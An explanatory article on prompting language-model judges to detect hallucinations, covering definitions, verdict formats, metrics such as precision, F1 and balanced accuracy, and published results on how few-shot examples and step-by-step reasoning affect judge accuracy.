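# Prompting language models to detect hallucinations, and telling weak reasoning from a misread task

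## What is a language model asked to do when it judges whether text is hallucinated?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. Researchers call the wrong parts hallucinations. Checking for them by hand is slow, so developers often use a second language model, called a model judge. They give the judge the text and written instructions on what to look for, then use its answer as the verdict. The judge's accuracy depends on those instructions, called the prompt, which are also the easiest part of the process to change.

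### Two meanings of "hallucination"

"Hallucination" can mean content that is false, or content that a particular source document does not support, whether or not it is true. The same sentence can be a hallucination under one meaning and not the other. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) calls agreement with the world factuality and agreement with the source faithfulness. Here is an invented news item, with a summary that a model might have written.

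> Source: The public swimming pool in Delft will close on 3 March so that builders can replace its roof. The work will take six weeks and cost €400,000. The café next door will stay open.
>
> Summary: The public pool in Delft, Vermeer's birthplace, will close in March for a €500,000 roof replacement and should reopen in April.

If the news item is accurate, the price is a hallucination in both senses. The phrase about Vermeer is true, since he did come from Delft, but nothing in the source supports it. A judge doing source-grounded detection, which means judging a text only against a supplied source, should flag it. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of summaries with expert labels, gives a starker example in which "water is odorless" is a hallucination if the source passage states that water smells. Judging only against the source is sensible wherever a model has to answer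 from supplied documents, as with a company chatbot that must stick to the company's manual.

The source-grounded meaning is older. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the input sentence. Summarization researchers then adopted the term, and the broader meaning, "false", spread as models became more capable.

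*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of source-grounded hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source, like the €500,000. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that a reader could not infer from the source, like Vermeer. Paraphrases and valid inferences are not hallucinations. "Should reopen in April" is a valid inference because six weeks from 3 March is 14 April.

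In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also factually wrong, so mixing up the two meanings did little harm. It probably does more now, because newer models add more that is true. Bao and colleagues needed a separate label, "benign", for additions that world knowledge supports and a reader would accept. For 21% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that was the worst label in the summary. (They had picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so this is not a typical rate, and human labellers often disagreed about the borderline cases too.)

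Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions. They argue that every definition includes a reference world to check claims against and a policy for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Suppose a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but not if it is the real world.

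The definitions are not fully unified. Liu and colleagues let a claim be true, false or unknown, and count a text as hallucinated only if at least one claim is false. The Delft article leaves the Vermeer phrase unknown, so the phrase does not count as a hallucination unless someone adds the rule that the article is complete. Maynez and colleagues would count it without that rule. A prompt that only tells a judge to "find hallucinations" therefore leaves the judge to choose a definition.

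### What the verdict looks like

Researchers collect verdicts in several forms. Each row below is a correct source-grounded verdict on the pool summary.

| Form | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One label for the whole text | Hallucinated |
| A label per claim | The pool will close in March: supported. Delft is Vermeer's birthplace: unsupported. The new roof costs €500,000: unsupported. The pool should reopen in April: supported. |
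| Marked spans (continuous stretches of words) | "Vermeer's birthplace"; "€500,000" |
| A written list of errors | Vermeer does not appear in the source. The cost is €400,000 in the source, not €500,000. |

A single label is easy to score, but it treats a summary with one error like a summary with five, and it doesn't help anyone fix the text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with the finer-grained alternatives, which judge individual claims or mark spans of text. A claim can contain several facts, so labeling it "unsupported" does not show which of them is wrong. One error can also appear in several claims, so a judge reports it more than once. With spans, people can reasonably mark the same error in different ways, for example as "€500,000" or as "a €500,000 roof replacement".

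Peisakhovsky and colleagues prefer the written list because a sentence can describe any error. But someone must then decide whether the judge's sentence and the human's describe the same error. The researchers gave this job to another model, GPT-4o, and checked its matches against those made by people. GPT-4o's matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 (both measures are explained below), which is good enough to make the approach workable.

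### The same item in three prompts

A zero-shot prompt has instructions and no examples. For the pool item it could read:

> Below are a source and a summary. List everything in the summary that the source does not support, even if it is true. Ignore anything that the summary leaves out. If there is nothing to list, write "None".

The source and the summary follow. A few-shot prompt keeps these instructions and adds several examples with their correct answers, before ending with the pool item:

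> Source: The bakery on Mill Lane opens at seven. Summary: The Mill Lane bakery opens at eight. Errors: The opening time is seven in the source, not eight.
>
> Source: Rain moved the school fair from Saturday to Sunday. Summary: Bad weather delayed the school fair. Errors: None.

The examples show both the format of the answer and how to apply the labelling rule. A judge can learn from the school fair example, for instance, that a loose paraphrase is acceptable. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used three examples, one of which had no errors. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), which pools six collections of human-marked spans, used four, also including one without errors.

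A step-by-step prompt, also called a chain-of-thought prompt, gets the model to write out its reasoning before the verdict. One more instruction is enough:

> Go through the summary claim by claim and compare each claim with the source. Write out your reasoning, then give the final list.

A good answer would now include the calculation involving 3 March and six weeks. A prompt can also combine examples with reasoning. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) recounts that chain-of-thought prompting began with examples that had the reasoning written in, and that instructing the model to reason without giving examples came later.

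All the zero-shot and few-shot prompts that Peisakhovsky and colleagues publish include an instruction to ignore omissions, but neither of their two step-by-step prompts includes it explicitly. When scores differ between the two kinds of prompt, some of the difference could come from the missing instruction rather than the reasoning.

A reasoning model needs no instruction to think step by step, because its developers have used reinforcement learning to train it to produce an internal chain of thought before it answers, as *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) explains. Users can instead adjust how much the model reasons, through a setting that OpenAI's current guide calls reasoning effort. Two of the company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reject any request to set it to "none". OpenAI's interface also hides the raw reasoning, so a user who wants to know why the judge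 flagged a phrase has to ask for an explanation in the answer.

These models can't be compared with and without reasoning, because their reasoning can't be turned off. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) makes that comparison with Qwen3, which has a built-in toggle. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for the older o3 and o4-mini, advises against adding "think step by step" to a reasoning model's prompt, saying it is unnecessary and sometimes hurts performance. It also recommends trying a prompt without examples first. OpenAI offers both as general advice, not as findings about hallucination detection.

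### Scoring the judge

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. For example, a judge might label 200 summaries, of which people had marked 80 as hallucinated and 120 as clean.

| | Hallucinated, according to people | Clean, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 60 true positives (TP) | 12 false positives (FP) |
| Judge passes it | 20 false negatives (FN) | 108 true negatives (TN) |

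The usual measures are all calculated from these four counts. The last column applies the same judge to a second invented test set, in which only 40 of the 800 summaries are hallucinated. The judge flags the same share of hallucinated summaries and the same share of clean ones as before, which gives TP = 30, FN = 10, FP = 76 and TN = 684.

| Measure | Formula | 40% hallucinated | 5% hallucinated |
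|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 60/72 = 0.83 | 30/106 = 0.28 |
| Recall, or sensitivity: share of hallucinated texts caught | TP / (TP + FN) | 60/80 = 0.75 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Specificity: share of clean texts passed | TN / (TN + FP) | 108/120 = 0.90 | 684/760 = 0.90 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 120/152 = 0.79 | 60/146 = 0.41 |
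| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 168/200 = 0.84 | 714/800 = 0.89 |

The judge has not changed, yet its F1 has nearly halved and its accuracy has gone up. Accuracy is the worst guide here, since a judge that never flagged anything would score 0.95 on the second set. Precision falls because clean texts now far outnumber hallucinated ones, and a 10% false alarm rate on a big pile swamps a 75% hit rate on a small one. With π for the share of hallucinated texts, a formula in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) makes the dependence explicit:

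precision = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) show in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that, with sensitivity and specificity held fixed, precision drops from 0.889 when half of the cases are positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand is.

Real test sets differ widely in how much of their text is hallucinated. In the summarization data that Huang and Lane collected, the share of hallucinated words ranges from 3% in one dataset to 46.6% in another. The PsiloQA detector, whose training examples nearly all contained hallucinations, got an F1 of 0.092 for flagging sentences in the first dataset and 0.906 in the second. People marked 91% of the texts in the second dataset as hallucinated, so a rule that flagged everything would have done about as well there. F1 scores from different test sets should not be compared without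 checking how much of each set is hallucinated.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing between judges. In one example, two judges are compared on a test set with 8.3% positives. Judge A has a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, against 0.57 and 0.92 for Judge B. B scores higher on F1 and accuracy, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. The paper assumes that the purpose is to compare how often different models misbehave, and its argument is convincing for that purpose. But an editor who has to read every flag also needs to know what share of them are false alarms, which balanced accuracy doesn't show. In the second invented test set, balanced accuracy is 0.825, yet 76 of the 106 flags are false alarms.

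The form of the verdict also limits which metrics can be used. A written list of errors has no true negatives, because nobody can count the errors that a judge rightly did not report, so only precision, recall and F1 remain. For spans, Huang and Lane label each token (a word or piece of one) as inside or outside a marked span, and compute the scores from those labels. This lowers precision when the judge marks more text than a person did. If a person marks "€500,000" and the judge marks "a €500,000 roof replacement", then, counting words, recall is 1 but precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.4, although the judge found the error.

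Another reason to look at more than one number is that every judge has a decision threshold, the amount of evidence of error it takes to flag a text. A prompt that lowers this threshold will usually raise recall and lower specificity without making the judge any better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

### Two ways to be wrong about a swimming pool

Suppose a judge receives the zero-shot prompt above and lists "should reopen in April" as an error because the source contains no reopening date. This is a reasoning failure, meaning that the judge applies the right labelling rule (checking the summary's claims against the source) but compares or infers wrongly. Here, it fails to infer April from the closing date and the six weeks of work.

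Another judge labels the summary as hallucinated because it leaves out the café. The judge compares the two texts correctly, since the café is in the source and not in the summary, but its instructions were to ignore omissions. This is a task-comprehension failure because the judge applies a different labelling rule from the one it was given.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues found both kinds of mistake among the false alarms of four large models. In one example, the judge rejects the claim that the Hayabusa2 spacecraft is Japanese, although the source calls it a Japanese spacecraft and gives its name in the next sentence. In another, the judge flags a summary of the same article for not calling the mission a major achievement.

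Scores do not distinguish weak reasoning from a misread task. In a count of individual errors, the April complaint and the café complaint are both false positives. Neither counts as a mistake when the whole text gets one label, because the pool summary does contain hallucinations, so "hallucinated" is the right answer even from a judge that objected only to the café. Some verdicts also fit either explanation. A judge that accepts "Vermeer's birthplace" may have checked the phrase against real-world facts instead of the source, or it may have tried to check the source and made a mistake. It takes further tests to find out which.

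## How much do annotated examples in the prompt help?

Adding annotated examples to the prompt usually makes a judge more accurate. In one 2025 test, the balanced accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 68.8% to 84.0% with nine examples. In another, the macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, rose from 85.4 to 88.7 with nine examples. But both tests also changed something besides the examples, and the examples in the test with the larger gain may have revealed the answers.

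### What an example can teach

The bakery and school fair examples in the pool prompt convey the format of the answer, the set of possible answers (a description of an error, or "None") and where the boundary between them lies. Neither contains any facts about the pool. An example about the same news item would:

> Source: (the same news item). Summary: Delft is spending half a million euros on its pool. Errors: The source gives the cost as €400,000, not half a million.

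A judge with this in its prompt can flag "€500,000" without checking the source at all.

Models may not learn the boundary from examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 12 models prompts with 16 examples, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models, and mostly stayed well above the scores without examples. Other changes generally lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in several of the models, and in the standard set-up, replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16. The models seemed to learn from the examples what kind of text and labels to expect, and much less about which label went with which text. Using more than eight examples added little.

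Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain this with a distinction between recognising a task and learning it. A model that only recognises the task uses the examples to work out what is wanted, then applies what it already knew from training. Its prediction y for a new text x doesn't depend on how the example texts xᵢ and labels yᵢ are paired:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

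Shuffling the labels in the annotated examples doesn't change the model's performance, which suggests that the model isn't learning the task from them. If it were learning the rule from the example-label pairs, wrong labels should make it perform worse.

Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition alone. To measure learning alone, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so that "positive" might become 1 for one test item and 0 for the next. Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed flat with larger models and more examples. Accuracy with arbitrary numbers rose with both, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with these numbers as with the real labels. The rise was smaller for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), a task close to source-grounded detection.

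These models were from 2023 or earlier. More recent work supports the distinction and suggests that models no longer need to be very large to learn from examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with little more than a billion parameters could follow examples with swapped labels, such as "hate" for "non-hate". *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two abilities to different attention heads, the model components that control which parts of the prompt it draws on.

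The difference between recognising a task and learning from the labels matters for a hallucination judge because "hallucination" has two meanings. A judge that only recognises the task will apply whichever meaning it learned in training. A judge has to learn from the labels in the examples that "Vermeer's birthplace" counts as an error even though it is true.

### Nine annotated summaries of the same article

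The largest reported gain comes from FaithJudge, a prompting method that Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested on FaithBench. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents that a search has supplied.)

FaithBench suits the method because it contains ten summaries of every passage, each by a different model. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect spans and labelled them Unwanted, Benign or Questionable. A summary with no marked spans is Consistent. The cases were deliberately hard, and none of the 12 detectors Bao and colleagues tried got above 58% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Tamber and colleagues used 750 summaries of 75 articles, more than the 660 in the original paper.

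The FaithJudge prompt contains the other nine summaries of the same article, with the annotators' spans, labels and references to the source. The judge decides whether the tenth summary is hallucinated. For the main results, Tamber and colleagues excluded the Benign and Questionable summaries, leaving 396 Unwanted and 203 Consistent ones. They compared the method with three zero-shot prompts. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, and the zero-shot figure for each model is its best result from the three prompts.

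| Judge | Best zero-shot prompt | Nine annotated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 68.8 | 84.0 |

Five of the six judges gained 9 to 15 points. The sixth, Llama-3.1 8B, gained nothing on that measure, but its macro F1 rose from 49.7 with the same zero-shot prompt to 61.0 with the annotated examples.

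The model's decision threshold changed. Balanced accuracy gives the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and macro F1, combined with the totals of 396 and 203, narrows down each rate. The rates below are derived from the published scores, except those for o3-mini with examples, for which Tamber and colleagues report the counts.

| Judge | Prompt | Hallucinated summaries flagged | Clean summaries passed |
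|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Zero-shot | 29% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Nine annotated summaries | 75–90% | 32–47% |
| o3-mini | Zero-shot | 44% | 94% |
| o3-mini | Nine annotated summaries | 81% (322 of 396) | 87% (176 of 203) |

With annotated examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1 8B flagged far more of both the hallucinated and the clean summaries, including over half of the clean ones, but it was no better at telling them apart.

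The o3-mini judge also flagged too few summaries at first, missing more than half of the hallucinated ones, so it too could have gained balanced accuracy just by lowering its threshold. If the evidence of error in clean and hallucinated texts follows two bell curves of equal width, as the textbook model of a threshold assumes, a lower threshold alone would have taken o3-mini from 69% to about 76%. To gain the remaining eight points, it had to get better at telling hallucinated summaries from clean ones.

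Tamber and colleagues also varied the number of annotated summaries in the prompt. With more examples, sensitivity rose noticeably, while specificity fell slightly but stayed high. This again looks like a mixture of better judgment and a lower threshold for flagging hallucinations.

The examples helped the judge much less with the borderline labels. It passed 50 of the 84 Benign summaries, whose worst fault was a true but unsupported addition. When Tamber and colleagues offered "Benign" as a possible verdict, the judge used it for only 10 of those 84 and called 51 consistent, although the annotations in its prompt used the same label. Human annotators often disagree about these cases, so nine annotated examples may not show a clear rule.

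If all the borderline summaries count as hallucinated, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench still rises, from 65.2% to 77.6%. Tamber and colleagues ran the same comparison on RAGTruth, which contains responses from six models to each source. Balanced accuracy rose by 4.6 points for summaries, 3.8 for answers to questions and 10.0 for descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

### The rule or the answer?

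FaithJudge is limited evidence about examples in general, because annotations of the same article can reveal the answer as well as the rule. Different models summarising one article may well make the same mistake, and FaithBench makes this more likely because some of its passages are designed to trick models, for instance by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. If one annotation shows that these are two different people, the judge can check for that mistake in every other summary of the passage.

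The neighbours also show how error-prone the article is. If eight of the nine contain hallucinations, the tenth probably does too, so a judge could do better than chance without reading it.

A simple control would be to give the judge nine annotated summaries of other articles. Any gain that remained would be due to the format, the labels or the rule rather than to facts about the case. Tamber and colleagues don't report such a run, but they do report the opposite extreme, a prompt with a tenth annotation, of the summary being judged.

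This is fine for FaithJudge's intended purpose, which is to rank new models by how often they hallucinate on a fixed set of articles. People annotate a few summaries of each article once, and the judge can reuse those annotations for every new model. A company that wants to check summaries of today's documents has no such annotations. The same problem comes up when models judge whether search results are relevant. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites earlier advice to use many examples from the same query as the item being judged, but rejects it as impractical for a large collection of queries.

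### Nine fixed examples from other data

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested something closer to what a developer could do. They asked 12 language models whether a document supports a statement, using 1,590 items from 14 existing test sets after correcting or removing bad labels. Every model got the same nine examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". The examples came from separate data, so they could not leak facts about the test items.

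All but one of the models improved. The table gives macro F1 for some of them. Seo and colleagues repeated the test for four models, using four more sets of examples built the same way.

| Judge | Zero-shot | Nine examples | Range over four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4–87.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3–85.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 | |
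| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5–84.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4–75.1 |

The paper is inconsistent about Qwen2.5 32B. One of its tables lists the few-shot score as 81.2, which would mean no gain. The higher figure is probably right, because it agrees with the repeat runs and the results for individual datasets. Those dataset results suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the model that did not gain. Its score on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, dropped from about 89 to about 81.

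Seo and colleagues tested different example sets and found little difference between them. Each model's scores varied by less than two points across the sets, and every set beat the zero-shot prompt. This is good evidence that their method works, but the method includes more than labelled examples.

First, the examples contain worked reasoning. Seo and colleagues checked and refined reasoning from models such as GPT-4o, then put it in the prompt with tags for the extraction, inference and conclusion steps. Both the zero-shot and few-shot prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, so that instruction can't explain the gain. But the judge might have benefited from seeing how to reason rather than from the labels.

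The few-shot prompt also changes the written rule. Under the zero-shot prompt, the judge should accept a statement that the document strongly implies. Under the few-shot prompt, the judge should use only the document and reject any statement containing information that isn't in it. That rule could make a judge stricter even without the examples.

The judges became stricter with the few-shot prompt. Seo and colleagues kept the ambiguous items as a separate set, and 32 of them depend on knowledge from outside the document. One requires knowing that a phonetic symbol in the document stands for the Spanish letter ñ. o1 accepted 27 of the 32 with the zero-shot prompt and 17 with the few-shot prompt. This test can't show whether the nine examples or the new wording caused the change. Running the few-shot prompt without its examples would be an easy way to find out.

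The gains were also uneven. o1's score rose from 85.4 to 90.9 on the 11 datasets that make up most of the collection, but fell from 81.9 to 78.5 on CoverBench, which has tables and other complicated formats. Seo and colleagues suggest that their examples, which did include some tables, couldn't cover the variety of formats in CoverBench. That would fit Min and colleagues' finding that examples work less well when their texts don't resemble the test items.

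### Which examples, and how many?

The balance of labels among the examples can greatly change how many answers a judge accepts, at least when the judge is a small model. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. On one dataset, people accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 86.0% when three examples were labelled accepted and one rejected, 58.0% when one was accepted and three rejected, and about 55% with two of each. A second dataset showed the same pattern.

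Examples with too many acceptances made the judge lenient, while examples with too many rejections had no effect. Ahmad and colleagues think this is because the judge already leaned towards acceptance. The result depends on a single lenient set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types, and nobody has repeated the test on hallucinations. If the result carries over, a prompt full of clean summaries would cause a judge to miss errors. The few-shot prompts by Peisakhovsky and colleagues and by Huang and Lane mostly contain examples with errors, with one clean example in three and one in four respectively. FaithJudge's examples also mostly contain errors, since 547 of the 750 FaithBench summaries have some kind of hallucination label, which gives an average of between six and seven of the nine neighbours.

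The effect of a single example depends on which one is chosen. When Ahmad and colleagues tried five different single examples, the judge's acceptance rate on the first dataset ranged from 53% to 71%. Part of that spread may come from differences in the answers, because the model writing them also saw the example. With four examples, of which no more than half were acceptances, the range shrank to about four percentage points.

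More examples help up to a point. In *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Bodla, Bhatnagar and Yang (2026) tested two small models on HaluEval, a collection that includes hallucinations written by ChatGPT, and found that gains levelled off at around ten examples. That is close to the eight that Min and colleagues found on other tasks, and to the nine in both of the 2025 tests.

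Bodla and colleagues mainly studied how to choose the examples. They compared methods that each pick two examples, and Phi-14B's accuracy on dialogues ranged from 65.3% to 75.9% depending on the method. The best result came from their own method, which trains a small network to find typical examples and then uses the same two for every test item. Their results tables have no zero-shot scores, so they don't show how much examples help.

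The strangest result in those tables came from choosing the examples most similar to the test item. This lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 14.7% on dialogues and 12.7% on question answering, where guessing would give about 50%. Falcon3-3B scored below 6% on both. A judge can only be wrong that often if something is systematically pointing it to the wrong label. Bodla and colleagues don't explain the result. One possible cause is that HaluEval pairs a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same question. The most similar example would then often be the other answer to the test question, which has the opposite label, and a judge that copied the label would nearly always be wrong. This can't fully explain the result, since the summaries come in pairs too and most models scored around 50% on those. If this explanation is right, examples about the same case, which give FaithJudge its advantage,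 can mislead a judge as easily as they can help it.

Correctly labelled examples can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labelled examples of positive and negative film reviews, then rewrote some of them with negations, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", and updated the labels to match. As the share of rewritten examples grew, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, sometimes to below the zero-shot score. Qiu and colleagues argue that the models took the negations as a sign of what the task was about. Similarly, a hallucination prompt in which every example error is a wrong number might lead a judge to check the numbers and miss other kinds of error, though this is untested.

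## How much does step-by-step reasoning help?

Letting a judge model reason before it gives a verdict usually makes it more accurate. In a comparison across six kinds of text, reasoning raised the average span F1 of GPT-5-mini from 0.425 to 0.498, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 0.298 to 0.442. But reasoning lowers some scores, and it can't supply facts the model lacks. Detectors trained for the job can do about as well without writing any reasoning.

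### What reasoning can do for a judge

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A judge that answers immediately has to compare the whole text with the whole source before it writes its first token, but one that reasons step by step can write down intermediate results and use them later. For the pool summary, it can list the claims, copy the relevant part of the source for each, and work out the reopening date before judging "April".

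Step-by-step reasoning also lets a model write out relevant facts from memory. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) gives an example in which the model has no source and has to check a sentence about the second album of Paul Mounsey, "a musician from Ireland". The model splits the sentence into two parts and accepts the part about the album. It then writes that Mounsey is Scottish and flags the part that says he is from Ireland.

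Recalling facts is useful when "hallucination" means false content, but it could do harm in source-grounded detection. A judge that writes "Vermeer came from Delft" in its reasoning may then accept the phrase in the pool summary. This would be knowledge interference, which means accepting unsupported content because it matches the judge's prior knowledge.

### Results on six tasks

The broadest evidence comes from SHAM-Bench, which has 6,461 examples. The open questions and biographies have no source text, so Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to retrieve reference text, which meant the judge always had something to compare with. Over half of the examples are summaries, but each task counts equally towards the average. The table gives span F1 without and with reasoning.

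| Task | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to open questions | 0.386 → 0.402 | 0.343 → 0.369 | 0.322 → 0.355 |
| Answers based on a supplied passage | 0.553 → 0.603 | 0.176 → 0.647 | 0.670 → 0.539 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.321 → 0.528 | 0.255 → 0.511 | 0.346 → 0.495 |
| Biographies | 0.486 → 0.525 | 0.362 → 0.328 | 0.261 → 0.384 |
| Summaries | 0.471 → 0.495 | 0.306 → 0.457 | 0.422 → 0.442 |
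| Translations | 0.331 → 0.435 | 0.347 → 0.338 | 0.278 → 0.338 |
| Average | 0.425 → 0.498 | 0.298 → 0.442 | 0.383 → 0.425 |

Three of the 18 scores in Huang and Lane's table fell with reasoning, although they write that it improved every model on every task. Qwen3-4B got worse on biographies and slightly worse on translations, and OLMo-3 got much worse on answers based on a passage. Only GPT-5-mini improved on all six tasks.

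The OLMo column also compares two different models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think. They had different training, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap. The other two columns are better evidence because each compares the same model with and without reasoning.

The prompt for all of these runs already contained examples and a short list of steps: read the source, analyse the answer, mark the errors. So the gains come on top of what examples and an outline of the procedure provide. (Huang and Lane also tried optimising the prompt automatically, with mixed results.)

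Descriptions of structured data are the only task on which all three models gained a lot, between 0.15 and 0.26. Checking a description of a restaurant against a database record means comparing many separate fields, so going claim by claim should help, but nobody has tested whether that explains the gain.

### Flagging too much and flagging too little

Part of the improvement came from correcting judges that flagged far too much or too little. Huang and Lane calculate F1 for each text and average the scores. On a clean text, one without hallucinations, a judge scores 1 if it marks nothing and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.13 on the clean texts without reasoning, so it marked something in roughly 87% of them. With reasoning, it averaged 0.67. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, by contrast, rarely marked anything, and it scored 0.28 on the texts with hallucinations, compared with 0.39 for the Think model.

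This probably explains the odd scores for answers based on a passage. People marked only about 4% of the words in these answers as hallucinated, so a judge that flags little does well and one that flags everything does badly. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct may have scored 0.670 on them largely because it flagged so little.

Averaging in this way can heavily reward a judge for marking nothing. RAGTruth supplies three of the nine test sets, and people marked no hallucinations in 1,732 of its 2,675 texts, according to *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). A judge that never marked anything would therefore average about 0.65 on these sets. GPT-5-mini with reasoning is more useful than such a judge but averages only 0.56, so a higher average on this data doesn't always mean a better detector.

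Recall and precision for whole responses show the change in threshold more directly. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for two large models on RAGTruth, with and without a step-by-step prompt.

| Judge and task | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 88.1 → 80.0 | 32.6 → 51.0 | 47.6 → 62.3 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 87.3 → 79.9 | 56.0 → 70.0 | 68.2 → 74.6 |
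| GPT-4o, structured data | 97.4 → 89.3 | 72.0 → 84.1 | 82.8 → 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, answers | 66.9 → 86.2 | 52.2 → 45.9 | 58.6 → 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, summaries | 88.7 → 86.8 | 54.4 → 58.6 | 67.4 → 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, structured data | 93.6 → 90.2 | 79.9 → 86.9 | 86.2 → 88.5 |

F1 rose in all six rows, by an average of 8.3 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4o flagged fewer responses when it reasoned step by step. It missed more hallucinations, but these figures imply that the share of clean responses it wrongly flagged fell by at least half on every task. On answers to questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught far more hallucinations but also wrongly flagged about two-thirds more of the clean responses. Developers who add a step-by-step instruction therefore need to measure whether it makes the judge stricter or more lenient.

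Reasoning models did not always score well either. Qwen3-32B averaged 69.6 and Qwen3-14B averaged 66.0, close to GPT-4o without the step-by-step prompt (66.2) and well below GPT-4o with it (74.5).

### Reasoning needs knowledge to work with

Without a source, the judge has to rely on what it can recall. Kadotani and colleagues tested this with 26,803 sentences that state simple facts, such as where a musician comes from. A model paraphrased each sentence, then changed one key phrase in the paraphrase to make it false. The same model then classified each version as containing misinformation or not.

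GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned first, and its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 73.5%. It also flagged about 11% of the true sentences instead of 4%, so its threshold for flagging a sentence had dropped. But a lower threshold alone could have raised its accuracy to at most 69%, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for o3-mini, so it also got better at telling true sentences from false ones. Llama 3.1 70B improved without flagging more true sentences. Its recall rose from 52.4% to 68.5% and its precision from 84.8% to 89.2%.

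These prompts contained ten examples, which included worked reasoning in the reasoning version, so the examples and the reasoning both contributed. The errors were also planted on request, although the paper's title refers to "own hallucinations". Kadotani and colleagues argue that the planted errors resemble natural ones because, when the model had to fill in the missing phrase itself, its wrong answers matched the planted ones more often than chance would predict. But the match rate was only 3.17%, compared with 0.775% by chance.

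The gains depended heavily on the subject. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught over 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. Kadotani and colleagues sorted the sentences into 20 groups by how many people had looked up their subjects on Wikipedia, and found that recall tended to be higher for the more popular groups (a rank correlation of 0.574). They conclude that reasoning works if the model has enough knowledge about the subject. Popularity is only a proxy for a model's knowledge, but the explanation is plausible, since reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

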